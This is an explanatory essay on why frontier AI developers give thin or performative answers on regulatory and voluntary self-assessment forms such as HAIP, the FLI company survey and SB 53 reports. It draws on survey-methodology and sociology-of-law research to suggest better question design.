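# Designing frontier AI risk self-assessment forms that resist minimal and performative answers

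## What are frontier AI self-assessment forms, and why do they draw thin answers?

A frontier AI self-assessment form is a questionnaire that a developer completes about its AI system or its own organisation, for a regulator, a public body or the public. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, with a handful of others in the United States, Europe and China. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is one trained on very broad data so that it can serve many purposes. Legislators need something easier to measure, and have mostly settled on the amount of computation used in training. California sets its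 threshold at 10²⁶ operations, while the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in any general-purpose model above 10²⁵.

Governments ask developers to describe their own risks because hardly anyone else can. A ministry mostly relies on the company to tell it what testers found and which safeguards failed in rehearsal. Kolt and colleagues, three of whom worked on the paper at Google DeepMind, hoped that regular reporting would make risks more widely known, push developers towards safer practice and let policymakers see enough of the technology to regulate it. Their demanding list of things to report includes harms that nearly happened, evidence that a model can deceive people or help with weapons, and cases where a company's internal procedures did not work or the company never adopted them. Answers with this detail would be very valuable, but companies often provide only a link or a sentence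 confirming that they take the matter seriously.

### The forms now in use

Five reporting schemes matter most to a frontier developer at the end of 2026. Not all are ordinary questionnaires, but in each the developer describes itself.

| Scheme | Who asks | Compulsory? | Kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Reporting Framework | The OECD, for the G7 | No | Structured questions on a code of conduct; mainly open text in version 1 |
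| Future of Life Institute company survey | A non-profit | No | Mainly multiple choice, with text boxes |
| Documentation form and model reports under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | The European Commission's AI Office | Signing the code is voluntary; the duties in the AI Act behind it are binding | Form: tick boxes, figures and short text. Report: long prose on prescribed topics |
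| Transparency reports under California's SB 53 | The State of California | Yes | No questions as such: the statute lists topics and the developer chooses the format |
| Internal-control standards under the White House accord | The US administration, with six companies | No | None yet |

The HAIP framework grew out of a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 governments agreed in 2023. They then asked the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, to find a way to monitor who follows it. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page, the questions follow the code's eleven actions. The first round opened in February 2025 and produced about two dozen reports. Version 2.0 has since extended the scheme beyond developers to organisations that deploy or supply advanced AI.

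The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, uses its survey as evidence for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies. It sent out 35 questions on 20 April 2026. Five of the nine companies in the index answered: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Elon Musk's xAI, which had answered earlier editions, did not.

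The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission can enforce them from August 2026. Companies that sign the Code of Practice keep a completed Model Documentation Form, which the AI Office can request. For models with systemic risk, they also send the office a Safety and Security Model Report around the time of release. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments in the report and state how far outside evaluators took part. New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, which the Future of Life Institute now includes alongside SB 53 when it briefs its graders.

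The White House accord is the newest of the five and the least settled. President Trump and executives of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company should set up: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor to assess them, and an independent committee of the board to receive everyone's reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement. The companies agreed on dates in early December. A Reuters story of 4 December 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House as saying that the signatories will have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place by 31 January 2027. Nobody has yet published those standards or a form for reporting against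 them, so what the internal team will write down, and in what format, is still undecided.

### What would count as a good answer

Disclosure quality has four parts: how complete an answer is (does it cover everything in the question?), how specific, how accurate, and how checkable (could an outsider find out whether it is true?). An answer can easily do well on one part and badly on another, so grading answers on a single scale from thin to full hides too much.

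Suppose a regulator wants to know who tested a model for dangerous capabilities before release, in which risk areas, with what access, for how long, and with what result. An invented developer replies:

> Independent experts tested the model in every risk area our framework covers. They had access appropriate to the task and sufficient time, and we addressed their findings before launch.

The reply is complete. Each of the five points gets its clause, and a reviewer with a tally sheet would award full marks. It is also so vague that it would be equally true of a two-day trial by a friendly consultant and of a three-month investigation. A second invented developer replies:

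> Two outside virologists used a version without safety filters for eleven days. It raised novices' scores on a protocol-planning task from 14% to 19%.

This answer is specific enough to change somebody's mind, but it names no virologist, report or model version, so a regulator who doubted the 19% could not check it. It also leaves out every risk except biology. Either answer could be accurate or false. A reader can see from the text whether an answer is complete and specific, but can judge its accuracy only if the answer can be checked. A form that scores what is visible will therefore tend to reward completeness and specificity and neglect accuracy and checkability.

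A ticked option can misstate the facts when read without its explanation. One question in the 2026 company survey was whether the model a company released was the same version that went through its final safety evaluations. Google DeepMind chose the option stating that it had modified the model further and described all the changes in the documentation. In the text box, it explained that the changes were very minor and that the summary model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention them. Its answer referred to the fuller report on the previous version, which it counted as its last "new" flagship. Without this candid explanation, the Future of Life Institute would have recorded a complete, definite answer that was wrong about the latest release. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual company claims and must take official reports as truthful, so only Google DeepMind could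 have corrected the answer.

### The effort of answering

The best-known explanation of poor answers comes from research on opinion surveys. In a 1991 article, *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys*, the psychologist Jon Krosnick observed that answering a question properly takes effort. People who would rather not make the full effort give an answer that is good enough to move on. Krosnick called this "satisficing", a term he borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon.

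Answering a question involves four steps, which Krosnick took from earlier cognitive research. The respondent first has to understand the question, including what its author meant by its vaguer terms. They then search their memory for relevant information and weigh it to form a judgement, which can be hard when the information conflicts. Finally, they express that judgement in the terms the questionnaire allows, for example by picking the nearest of five options. Krosnick calls doing all four steps carefully "optimising".

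Satisficing can be weak or strong. A weak satisficer goes through all four steps carelessly, stopping the search of memory early and settling for a rough judgement. A strong satisficer skips retrieval and judgement, works out from the question what sort of answer would look reasonable, and gives that. A weak satisficer's answer still contains some information about the world because it draws on some memories, while a strong satisficer's answer mostly reflects the form.

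Satisficing leaves recognisable traces, and Krosnick tied them to the two strengths:

- Taking the first acceptable option. In a printed list this favours options near the top; when an interviewer reads the list aloud it favours the last ones, which are freshest in mind.
- Agreeing with whatever the statement says, which survey researchers call acquiescence. A weak satisficer thinks first of reasons to agree and stops there. A strong one agrees out of politeness or habit.
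- Giving the same rating to every item in a series.
- Answering "don't know" when some thought would have produced an opinion.

The first is typical of weak satisficing, the last two of strong, and agreement can be either.

How often people satisfice depends on three things: the difficulty of the task, the respondent's ability to perform it, and the motivation to perform it well. Survey researchers often write the relation as a ratio:

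likelihood of satisficing ∝ task difficulty ÷ (ability × motivation)

Nobody has measured the terms on a common scale, so the formula is useful for remembering the theory but not for calculation. Because it multiplies ability by motivation, it predicts that a very able respondent who does not care will still satisfice. The evidence is decent but uneven. *Education Moderates Some Response Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Narayan and Krosnick, 1996) pooled a large set of earlier question-wording experiments and found that several of these effects were stronger among people with less schooling, as we would expect if ability matters. Acquiescence also has rival explanations, such as deference to the interviewer, that have little to do with effort.

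Parts of this apply easily to a frontier developer. A question such as "Describe your approach to risk management" is difficult at the first step because it could mean almost anything, and the easiest reading is the one that an existing policy page already answers. "Not applicable" can stand in for "don't know". A row of identical claims that each safeguard is "fully implemented" resembles the row of identical ratings. But Krosnick was explaining the behaviour of one person, answering from memory about his or her own opinions, with nothing to gain or lose by the result, and none of those three conditions holds for a company.

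### When the respondent is a company

Official statisticians have long sent questionnaires to firms, and they found early on that the four steps did not fully describe how firms answer. *A Hybrid Response Process Model for Business Surveys* (2010), by Diane Willimack and Elizabeth Nichols of the US Census Bureau, sets out a fuller sequence. Before anyone reads a question, the firm must have recorded the relevant information, someone must work out which employee should respond, and that employee must fit the task in among others. The four steps follow, though retrieval now includes going through records and asking colleagues as well as searching memory. Finally, the firm decides whether to release the answer, a step that opinion polls don't have.

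Information can be lost at each added step. Firms keep records for their own purposes, so a question is easy to answer if it matches how those records are organized. Otherwise, someone must reconcile systems that were never meant to match, which usually produces an estimate or a blank. The person who receives the form may work in policy or communications and know little about, for instance, how evaluators got access to an unfiltered model. Ability, in Krosnick's sense, then means being able to get answers from busy engineers. *Organizational Survey Nonresponse* (Donald Tomaskovic-Devey, Jeffrey Leiter and Shealy Thompson, 1994) adds that an employee may have the knowledge and be willing to answer but lack the authority to speak for the firm.

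The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) told companies that they could share the link with colleagues, save their progress between sections, and skip any question that was difficult or inconvenient. That survey and its successor asked for the name and mission of each technical safety team and its approximate number of full-time technical staff, with each person counted once. In 2026 OpenAI named two leaders and eight subteams or projects but gave no numbers. Anthropic repeated its answer from the year before nearly word for word, saying it had "multiple teams" and giving a list of links that ended with "and more". Only Z.ai gave a headcount, "10+".

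The business-survey account suggests an innocent reason why companies give so few numbers. The institute's definition of technical safety research ranges from interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) to risk modelling, and no personnel database is likely to sort people that way. An overloaded respondent would also reuse last year's text. But a company might equally know how many people do this research to within five and not want rivals, journalists and graders to know, and its published answer would look the same.

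Legal review makes the ambiguity worse. Suppose an engineer writes that a filter missed 3% of dangerous requests in testing. A lawyer worried about future litigation changes this to "our filters perform strongly", and the communications team adds a line about the company's mission. The final version is vaguer than the draft and took more work. Satisficing doesn't explain this, since nobody was saving effort. Research on business surveys doesn't help much either, because most of it concerns statistical agencies that promise to keep a firm's answers confidential and publish only totals. By contrast, the OECD and the Future of Life Institute publish answers under the company's name, and the institute has experts grade them.

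The most useful work on the part that organisations' interests play comes from the sociology of law. Lauren Edelman studied how American employers reacted to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbade discrimination without specifying in much detail how to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she used a survey of 346 organisations to trace when they created equal-opportunity offices and anti-discrimination rules. She argued that organisations respond to an unclear legal demand by creating visible structures that look like compliance. These structures, which she called symbolic, show regulators, courts and employees that the employer is paying attention, while leaving managers a good deal of freedom over what they do in practice. She thought them most likely where the law is ambiguous, regulates procedures more than results, and is weakly enforced.

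Edelman, Linda Krieger, Scott Eliason and others later examined about a thousand federal discrimination rulings (*When Organizations Rule*, 2011). They found that judges had increasingly adopted employers' own idea of compliance, treating the existence of a grievance procedure or a written policy as a sign of fair treatment, often without looking into whether it worked.

All three of Edelman's conditions hold, to differing degrees, for frontier AI reporting. Kolt and colleagues observed in 2024 that governments were increasingly mandating reports while leaving their precise scope and form open to interpretation. The White House accord consists almost entirely of structures. Each signatory is to have a team and an auditor by 31 December, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model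 safety’*. A company could meet every deadline so far without anyone having learned anything about a model. Even the Future of Life Institute, a severe critic of the companies, includes participation in the HAIP framework and in its own survey among the indicators it collects evidence on. Its graders can read the answers and decide how much weight to give these indicators, but an indicator that records whether a company submitted a form gives a careless form the same credit as a careful one.

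A structure that a firm sets up for show can still acquire a staff, a budget and people who believe in the job, and begin to have real effects. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Where employers had made particular people or committees responsible for diversity, the share of women and Black employees in management tended to rise afterwards. Diversity training, though equally visible, did little. That reporting forms could become effective in the same way is a guess. The evidence comes from employment law, where an aggrieved worker could sue, whereas the people a frontier model might harm can seldom know what the developer's form left out.

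### Minimal and performative answers

Bad answers to self-assessment forms can be minimal or performative. A minimal answer, such as "not applicable", a bare link, or a ticked box with no explanation, saves effort by meeting the formal requirement with as little information as possible. Companies write performative answers to look responsible. These may take a lot of effort, but they are longer or more polished than the information in them warrants.

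The 2026 company survey appears to contain both minimal and performative answers. Anthropic and Meta both described the status of their safety frameworks as "Published & substantially implemented". The form requested a brief note with that option, saying which elements were still missing and when they would be ready, but neither company added one. The Future of Life Institute also asked whether each company had a plan for keeping the very advanced AI it hopes to build controllable, safe and beneficial. OpenAI linked to a page on its approach and several pieces of relevant research, then described its recent recapitalisation and its foundation's initial $25 billion commitment to curing disease and "AI resilience". Most of that added passage gives a grader no information about how OpenAI would control a dangerous model. It would be unfair to blame only OpenAI, because the institute's 2025 instructions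 had described the survey as a chance to "showcase additional information", and OpenAI may have been following them.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind of thin answer can worsen the other or leave it unchanged. A minimum word count rules out answers that are only a link, but it gives a company already inclined to perform more room to do so, and developers can easily generate a few hundred extra words with their own products. A strict word limit cuts padding but gives reluctant respondents an excuse to stop early. Clearer questions, fields that match the company's records and a longer deadline all make the form easier to complete, so they should help with minimal answers, but there is no reason to expect them to make a company more willing to report a safeguard that failed. Kolt and colleagues address motive by proposing a reciprocity rule, under which only developers that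 contribute safety information receive what others contribute. This gives companies a reason to take part, but a weaker reason to contribute anything awkward unless there is a standard for what counts as a contribution.

Minimal and performative answers are not always easy to tell apart, because the text often doesn't show the motive. A lawyer may cut an answer down to "see our framework" for reasons unrelated to laziness, and a busy policy officer may paste in three paragraphs of mission statement, which looks performative, just to save time. Changing the form can sometimes reveal the motive. For example, where companies have left out their safety headcounts, the institute could let each one use its own definition of safety staff, provided that it stated the definition. That would remove most of the work and leave the figure just as revealing. If companies then gave the numbers, effort had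 been the obstacle. If they still left the boxes empty, a better-worded question would be unlikely to change that.

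## What do developers write when given an open text box?

Version 1 of the HAIP framework left developers almost free to write what they liked. The OECD asked them 39 questions in seven sections, and all but one had an open text box. It set no page limit and let each organisation decide whether to describe a single model or the whole company. Under the first round's rules, OECD staff checked that every question had an answer and that the links worked, but did not assess the substance of the answers.

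### The first Hiroshima round

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, compared the reports that 24 organisations had submitted by late November 2025, and surveyed and interviewed people who write, read or use such reports. About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other pages, and about a third answered some questions by referring back to earlier answers. Several organisations marked multiple questions "not applicable". Thirteen reports described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with material on particular models, and one was mainly about specific models, so different organisations' answers to the same question were often about different things.

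The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Bogen and colleagues list Microsoft's at 60 pages, OpenAI's at 30, Google's at 28 and Anthropic's at 10. Fayston Preparatory School, a South Korean school that also took part, submitted 14 pages. Their list does not include Meta or xAI.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is a complete ten-page form that contains little information itself. Of its 39 answers, 36 refer the reader elsewhere, nearly always to a named section of the company's Transparency Hub. The other three are a "yes" to whether it uses incident reports, two sentences on staff training, and a paragraph on how users learn that they are talking to an AI. One question on information security has five numbered parts, including how often the company reviews its security measures and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. Anthropic answered all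 five with one sentence naming two sections of the hub. The title of one section includes "Insider Threat Safeguards", which suggests that the company has such a programme.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is three times as long and mostly prose. Its answer on red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its faults) gives specific facts about the effort. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, and gave them several versions of the model over several months. The reader has to follow a link to the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, to learn what the testers found.

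Other OpenAI answers are less specific than they look. OpenAI answered the question about how it identifies risks by describing "a combination of methods, spanning all stages of development", with an example about aligning models to human preferences. It reused this passage almost word for word in its answer about promoting data quality and reducing harmful bias, then added some points about filtering data. In response to the question on risk metrics, it listed kinds of metric, such as the frequency of flagged outputs, but gave no values.

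Bogen and colleagues found these weaknesses across the round. Most organisations described how they govern AI without making clear which measures were in operation and which were planned or on trial. They wrote about red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test scores. OpenAI's statement that material findings "can be fed back into model update cycles", for example, would be true whether this happened every week or had never happened.

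### Why the best-equipped developers may write the least

Bogen and colleagues concluded that companies under intense public scrutiny, with the capacity to answer in detail, "may paradoxically provide less granular information". This runs against what the satisficing ratio would suggest, since a large developer with policy staff, lawyers and engineers should be more able to answer than a small consultancy. Some foundation model developers wrote at length about their institutions but stayed vague about how their policies work in practice. Others gave short, uniform answers that pointed to links. Smaller organisations more often wrote their answers in the text box itself.

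This is partly because large developers already have system cards, policies and blog posts that their lawyers have cleared, and linking to them takes minutes. Small firms without such documents have to write something new. Famous developers also run more risk with each new sentence. Bogen and colleagues think competitive position and exposure to regulation probably shaped the answers, though they did not try to separate the two.

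The pattern rests on a careful reading of a small set of reports, without a published coding of each answer. It also has exceptions, such as Microsoft, which is well known and wrote the longest report. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all took part in the round and also donate to the Brookings Institution, which published the study. Their donations are unrestricted, and the finding is not flattering to them.

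A link can also lead to more information than any text box would hold, but the reader has to find the relevant lines and then do the same for 23 other organisations. The linked page may change, too. Anthropic referred readers to its Model Report for "the latest information" about training data, so its answer to a form dated April 2025 could change whenever it released a model.

### Questions that a "yes" would satisfy

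Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which took the form "Does your organization do X?" without asking what X consisted of. The wording of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* supports this. Eighteen of its 39 questions open with a yes-or-no question, 14 of them with the words "Does your organization". Most of the 18 then ask "If so, how?" or request examples, but seven ask for nothing further.

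One of the seven is whether the organisation discloses privacy policies covering personal data, prompts and outputs. An organisation could answer this honestly and completely with "yes". Companies tended to confirm that they had privacy policies but wrote little about, for instance, how they obscure personal details in training data. Their answers on accountability were even less detailed. Asking whether something exists encourages companies to point to one of Edelman's symbolic structures.

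Several questions also combine separate topics. In one box, the company has to describe its risk metrics and their caveats, whether a wide range of people can report incidents, and whether it rewards those who disclose faults. A respondent can write two paragraphs about the easiest of these, and a quick reader will think the whole question has been answered.

Better wording would have helped only to a limited extent. All eight questions in the section on risk management and security begin with "how", "what" or "when", and Anthropic answered all eight by referring readers elsewhere.

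### How the OECD read the same reports

The OECD's own analysis, published four months before the Brookings study, is much more positive. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) drew on the first 20 submissions to describe what organisations do. According to the OECD's summary of the findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, while watermarks and other ways of marking AI-generated content are still mostly pilots at larger firms. Participants also reported that writing the answers had made their technical, legal and executive teams talk to each other and settle who was responsible for what, a benefit that readers of the forms could not see.

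The two analyses differ because Perset and Fialho Esposito were collecting practices, for which a mention is enough, while Bogen and colleagues wanted to know whether an outsider could tell how well a practice worked. An earlier OECD post, *Shaping trustworthy AI*, reported that all 19 of the first participants, including OpenAI, Google and the South Korean school, used "multi-layered strategies" to manage AI risks. Because all 19 can truthfully give that answer, it doesn't help anyone tell them apart.

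Participants asked the OECD for drop-down menus, structured response options and clearer guidance. They strongly opposed any ranking of reports because, they argued, it would punish honesty. This concern is reasonable, since a company that admits to a gap would look worse than one that avoids mentioning it. But participants also have a self-interested reason to oppose ranking. Bogen and colleagues observe that companies may resist closer comparison if it would expose where they lag behind their peers.

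### When open text is compulsory

The HAIP round was small and voluntary. Machine-learning researchers have written a far larger set of open-text answers, and they were required to. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, required every paper to include a broader impact statement covering good and bad consequences for society. A year later it replaced the separate statement with a checklist.

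In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The mean length was 169 words and the median 138. To count opt-outs, they treated any statement over 60 words as a genuine attempt and read the 361 shorter ones. They judged that 185 papers, about 10%, had opted out, some with just the words "Not applicable".

Many of those opt-outs were probably sincere. The organisers had told researchers with very theoretical work that they could write this, and 25% of theory papers included an opt-out, compared with 2% of applied ones. The gap should have been smaller if researchers had used the phrase mainly to avoid answering. A regulator would be wrong to treat every "not applicable" as evasion, or to accept them all.

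The statements tilted towards good news. Ashurst and colleagues found an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" per statement and 3.6 synonyms of "negative". Synonyms of "strength" appeared about twice as often as synonyms of "limitation". They call this a crude measure, since a sentence about helping hospitals contains none of the words on the list. But Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) found a similar tilt when they closely read 300 of the statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. Some authors left out negative consequences, and others added a short caveat near the end. Thirty per cent of the statements discussed efficiency, often without linking it to society, while 19% discussed privacy and 6% jobs.

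The conditions encouraged short answers. Nobody set a standard for quality, and the organisers had promised not to reject a paper on the basis of its statement alone. In a small survey by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, which both studies cite, most authors had spent less than two hours on the task. Those who wanted help got a 191-word example and a stock sentence for work with no foreseeable consequences. The average statement was about as long as the example, though that may be a coincidence. Some authors copied the stock sentence verbatim.

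These authors were mostly academics with little to lose, so the bias towards good news should, if anything, be stronger in a company describing its own product. Companies may give fewer minimal answers, though. Papers written only by people in industry opted out slightly less often than purely academic ones (7% against 11%), although the 7% represents only eight statements. A frontier developer can evidently fill an open box well when it assigns people to the job. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an early large language model. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis.

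### When developers choose the questions too

Companies have even more freedom in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out how they will find and limit catastrophic risks, because they choose the topics as well as the answers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks that companies had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. It used 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, and scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%. The total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

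The low marks partly reflect a high standard, because the graders deliberately chose criteria from industries with decades of practice. But a company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, and each part of that score comes from something at least one developer had already been willing to put in writing. Difficulty or secrecy may explain why no company gets close to 100%, but neither explains the gap between 18% and 54% well.

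Much of that gap comes from hedging. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing important steps, including a pause in development, and the graders scored these lower than firm commitments. This is partly why Google DeepMind ranked just behind Meta. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

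Anthropic's top rank makes it harder to judge a company by its answers on a form. Its HAIP report was the thinnest of any leading American developer's, but most of the documents it pointed to were similar to the one that received the highest mark here. A high mark shows only what a company has written, however. Stelling and colleagues did not assess whether companies keep their commitments or whether the promised procedures are any good, and they note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite having undertaken to share evaluation results. Their organisation, SaferAI, had also helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

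### Getting more out of a box

Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2009), in *Open-Ended Questions in Web Surveys*, tested ways to get better open answers in three web surveys of students at Washington State University. They varied the size of the answer box, told some students that they could write more than would fit in it, and introduced some questions with a short clarification or an explanation of why the answer mattered. They measured the amount and type of information in the answers, the response time, and how many students left the question blank.

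Smyth and colleagues found that a larger answer box made little difference to students who responded early but substantially improved the answers of those who responded late. An introduction or explanation that drew attention to length and quality helped both groups. This fits the theory of satisficing, since late responders are generally less motivated and so rely more on the page to judge how much to write.

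A larger box can also discourage people from answering. *The Influence of the Answer Box Size on Item Nonresponse*, another randomised experiment with students, found that respondents left large boxes empty more often than small ones. A motivating text raised the response rate for both sizes but did not remove the gap. On a form such as HAIP, which did not allow blanks, reluctant respondents would presumably enter "not applicable" or a link instead.

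Box size probably matters very little to an AI company, whose staff will draft the answers in a shared document and paste them in after legal review. The introductory sentence is more likely to help. Bogen and colleagues found that participants were unsure whether to write about the organisation or particular systems, and the audience for the reports was unclear. Two lines stating who will read an answer and what they will decide with it would settle questions that each company otherwise has to guess at, but would not change the response of a company that understands the question and would rather not answer it.

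Text boxes that ask a narrow question can also fail to get a useful answer. The company survey's question about a plan for controlling very advanced AI also appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), where companies with an unpublished plan had to explain briefly why they had not published it. Zhipu, now Z.ai, replied in one sentence that its models had not yet reached that level. OpenAI ticked the same option and linked to a published page about its approach, but did not explain why the plan was unpublished.

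### Follow-up questions from a chatbot

An interviewer would have asked again instead of accepting OpenAI's link, and language models can now do the same on a web form. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing (2025)* describes an experiment in which 1,800 people answered a web survey while chatbots asked them to elaborate and sorted their answers into categories. The open answers became more detailed and informative, but people found the survey slightly less pleasant. The chatbots also assigned some categories wrongly, partly because people tended to agree with the category a chatbot suggested. A regulator's chatbot that asked "So you tested for all four risks?" would likewise be suggesting an answer to the company.

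The kind of follow-up also matters. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys (2025)* compared four kinds in a study with 64 participants, in which a chatbot asked for more description, a particular occasion, the meaning of a term, or a reason. All four could draw out useful material, and the best choice depended on the survey's purpose. For a developer that writes "we red-team our models before release", asking for a particular occasion looks the most promising, because a stock paragraph can't answer "When did a red team last delay a launch, and what had it found?"

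But these respondents had no reason to hide anything. *Dynamic Surveys (2026)* warns that personalised follow-ups lengthen a survey and can overwhelm people, and suggests that the software could simplify its questions when answers become short or repetitive. That would be considerate to tired volunteers, but on a regulatory form, companies would learn that they can get easier questions by writing less.

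### When a language model writes the answer

The NeurIPS statements date from 2020, when a long answer still cost somebody an afternoon. Ashurst and colleagues could reasonably use length as a rough sign of engagement. That has since stopped working. A policy officer can give a language model the question and last year's submission and have 800 fluent words within a minute. Here is an invented example of the kind of thing that comes out:

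> Our multidisciplinary evaluation team conducts iterative adversarial testing across text, image and agentic modalities, with findings triaged through a tiered severity matrix before each release gate.

It sounds specific, and it could describe almost any developer. Nobody needed to open a file or ask an engineer to write it.

In Krosnick's terms, the drafting tool makes an answer easier to express but does not by itself supply the memory or records the answer should draw on. A strong satisficer, who answers without consulting either, used to write something short but can now produce a long answer that readers will easily mistake for careful work. This is an inference from what the tools do, not a finding from a trial on companies. A model with access to a company's test logs could also improve the answer by finding figures that a busy employee would have left out. Whether it does will depend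 on what the company lets it search and what the lawyers leave in.

A company can also use its own model to answer a chatbot interview by pasting in each follow-up question. The exchange would get longer without anyone looking up a fact. If the chatbot asks about a particular occasion, inventing an incident is riskier than writing generalities that commit the company to nothing, because a former employee could expose the lie.

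Bogen and colleagues propose showing respondents short examples of good reporting, paired with narrower sub-questions, such as who has the authority to decide in a high-risk situation. The idea is sensible, but drafting tools also make examples easier to imitate. NeurIPS authors copied their stock sentence even when they had to do it by hand, and with a language model every company could produce a respectable imitation of an example. An example would be safer if its value depended on details that only the respondent could supply, such as the date of a test or the result that changed a decision.

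### What a closed list would miss

There are still good reasons to keep some open text, because whoever writes a list of options can include only the risks they have thought of. Among the NeurIPS statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues read, a paper on planning the work of community health workers pointed out that a data-entry error could make its algorithm recommend the wrong action, and that automated calls might replace the workers. A genetics paper warned that risk scores built mostly on people of European ancestry could widen gaps in health. A general list might have offered "bias" and "employment", and ticking those two boxes would have left out most of this detail. Bogen and colleagues kept most of their own survey open so that the researchers' assumptions wouldn't limit people's answers.

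Giving a company space to mention unforeseen risks doesn't make it look for them. None of the 12 safety frameworks scored above 10% on the criterion about finding entirely new categories of risk, although the companies were free to write about it. A regulator that wants to know how developers search for unfamiliar dangers will have to ask them directly.

Prose can also preserve reasoning and doubt. Cohere's framework rejects nuclear and radiological risks, and the risk of AI systems copying themselves, on the grounds that the research on them is methodologically immature. Many specialists would dispute that, and they can because Cohere wrote down its reasoning. A checklist would have shown them only empty boxes. The hedges that lose companies marks are also informative. If a form had asked whether a developer had a policy on pausing, one that "may consider" a pause would probably have ticked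 "yes", which would have hidden the hedge from readers.

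## Should a form ask for all that apply, or for a yes or no on every item?

An empty box on a select-all list can mean that the item does not apply, that the respondent is undecided, or that the respondent never noticed it. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues set out these three meanings in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (2006), following the survey researchers Seymour Sudman and Norman Bradburn, who warned against select-all questions in 1982. Asking for a yes or no on every item removes most of the doubt, because respondents can mark "no" explicitly and a blank is clearly a missing answer.

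OpenAI left a blank of this kind in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 company survey. Asked which groups its whistleblowing policy protects from retaliation, OpenAI ticked five of the six listed, all except former employees. Two questions later, it wrote that some reporting channels, "such as speaking to your current HR representative", are open only to current employees, which suggests that former employees can use the others. The blank may mean that the policy doesn't protect former employees, or that someone missed the box.

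The share of blanks that mean "no" varies by question. In *Endorsement of Select All versus Forced Choice Response Options*, Kaplan, Yu and Williams (2025) put the same questions to 1,008 members of a web panel, about half of them in each format. When asked which of ten mobile apps they had used to buy something, 15% of the select-all group ticked nothing and 16% of the yes/no group answered "no" to every app, so nearly all the empty lists were probably honest noes. On a list of ways to look for work, 5% of the select-all group ticked nothing, but in the yes/no group fewer than 1% answered "no" throughout and another 5% skipped the question, so most of the empty lists were probably skips. A researcher with only the select-all data could not have told the two cases apart. A "none of these" box would help with a wholly empty list, but not with a single blank among several ticks.

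### Why people say yes more often

Smyth and colleagues compared select-all lists with item-by-item yes/no questions by randomly assigning undergraduates at Washington State University to one format or the other. They made 16 comparisons, 15 in web surveys and one on paper, with questions about campus food, sports, admissions and the university's budget. Students marked an average of 4.1 options per question on the select-all lists and answered yes to an average of 5.0 in the yes/no format. The yes/no average was higher in all 16 comparisons, though one difference fell just short of statistical significance. In the web surveys, students also spent about two and a half times as long on the yes/no questions.

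Clicking "no" takes time too, but Smyth and colleagues thought the difference in response time was too large to be explained by that alone. They argued that many students with a select-all list were satisficing, meaning they ticked a few options that obviously applied and moved on. Students who took longer than average over a select-all list marked 5.6 options, while the quicker ones marked 3.7. With yes/no questions, quicker and slower students marked nearly the same number. On eight of the ten select-all questions that Smyth and colleagues showed in both normal and reversed order, the quicker students also chose an option significantly more often when it was among the first three than when it was among the last three.

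Acquiescence, the tendency to say yes whatever the question, could also produce more yes answers. To test this, Smyth and colleagues added a "don't know" or "neutral" option to two of the yes/no questions. If undecided students had been saying yes to be agreeable, the new option should have taken answers from "yes". It did not, and on the question about sports it took them mainly from "no".

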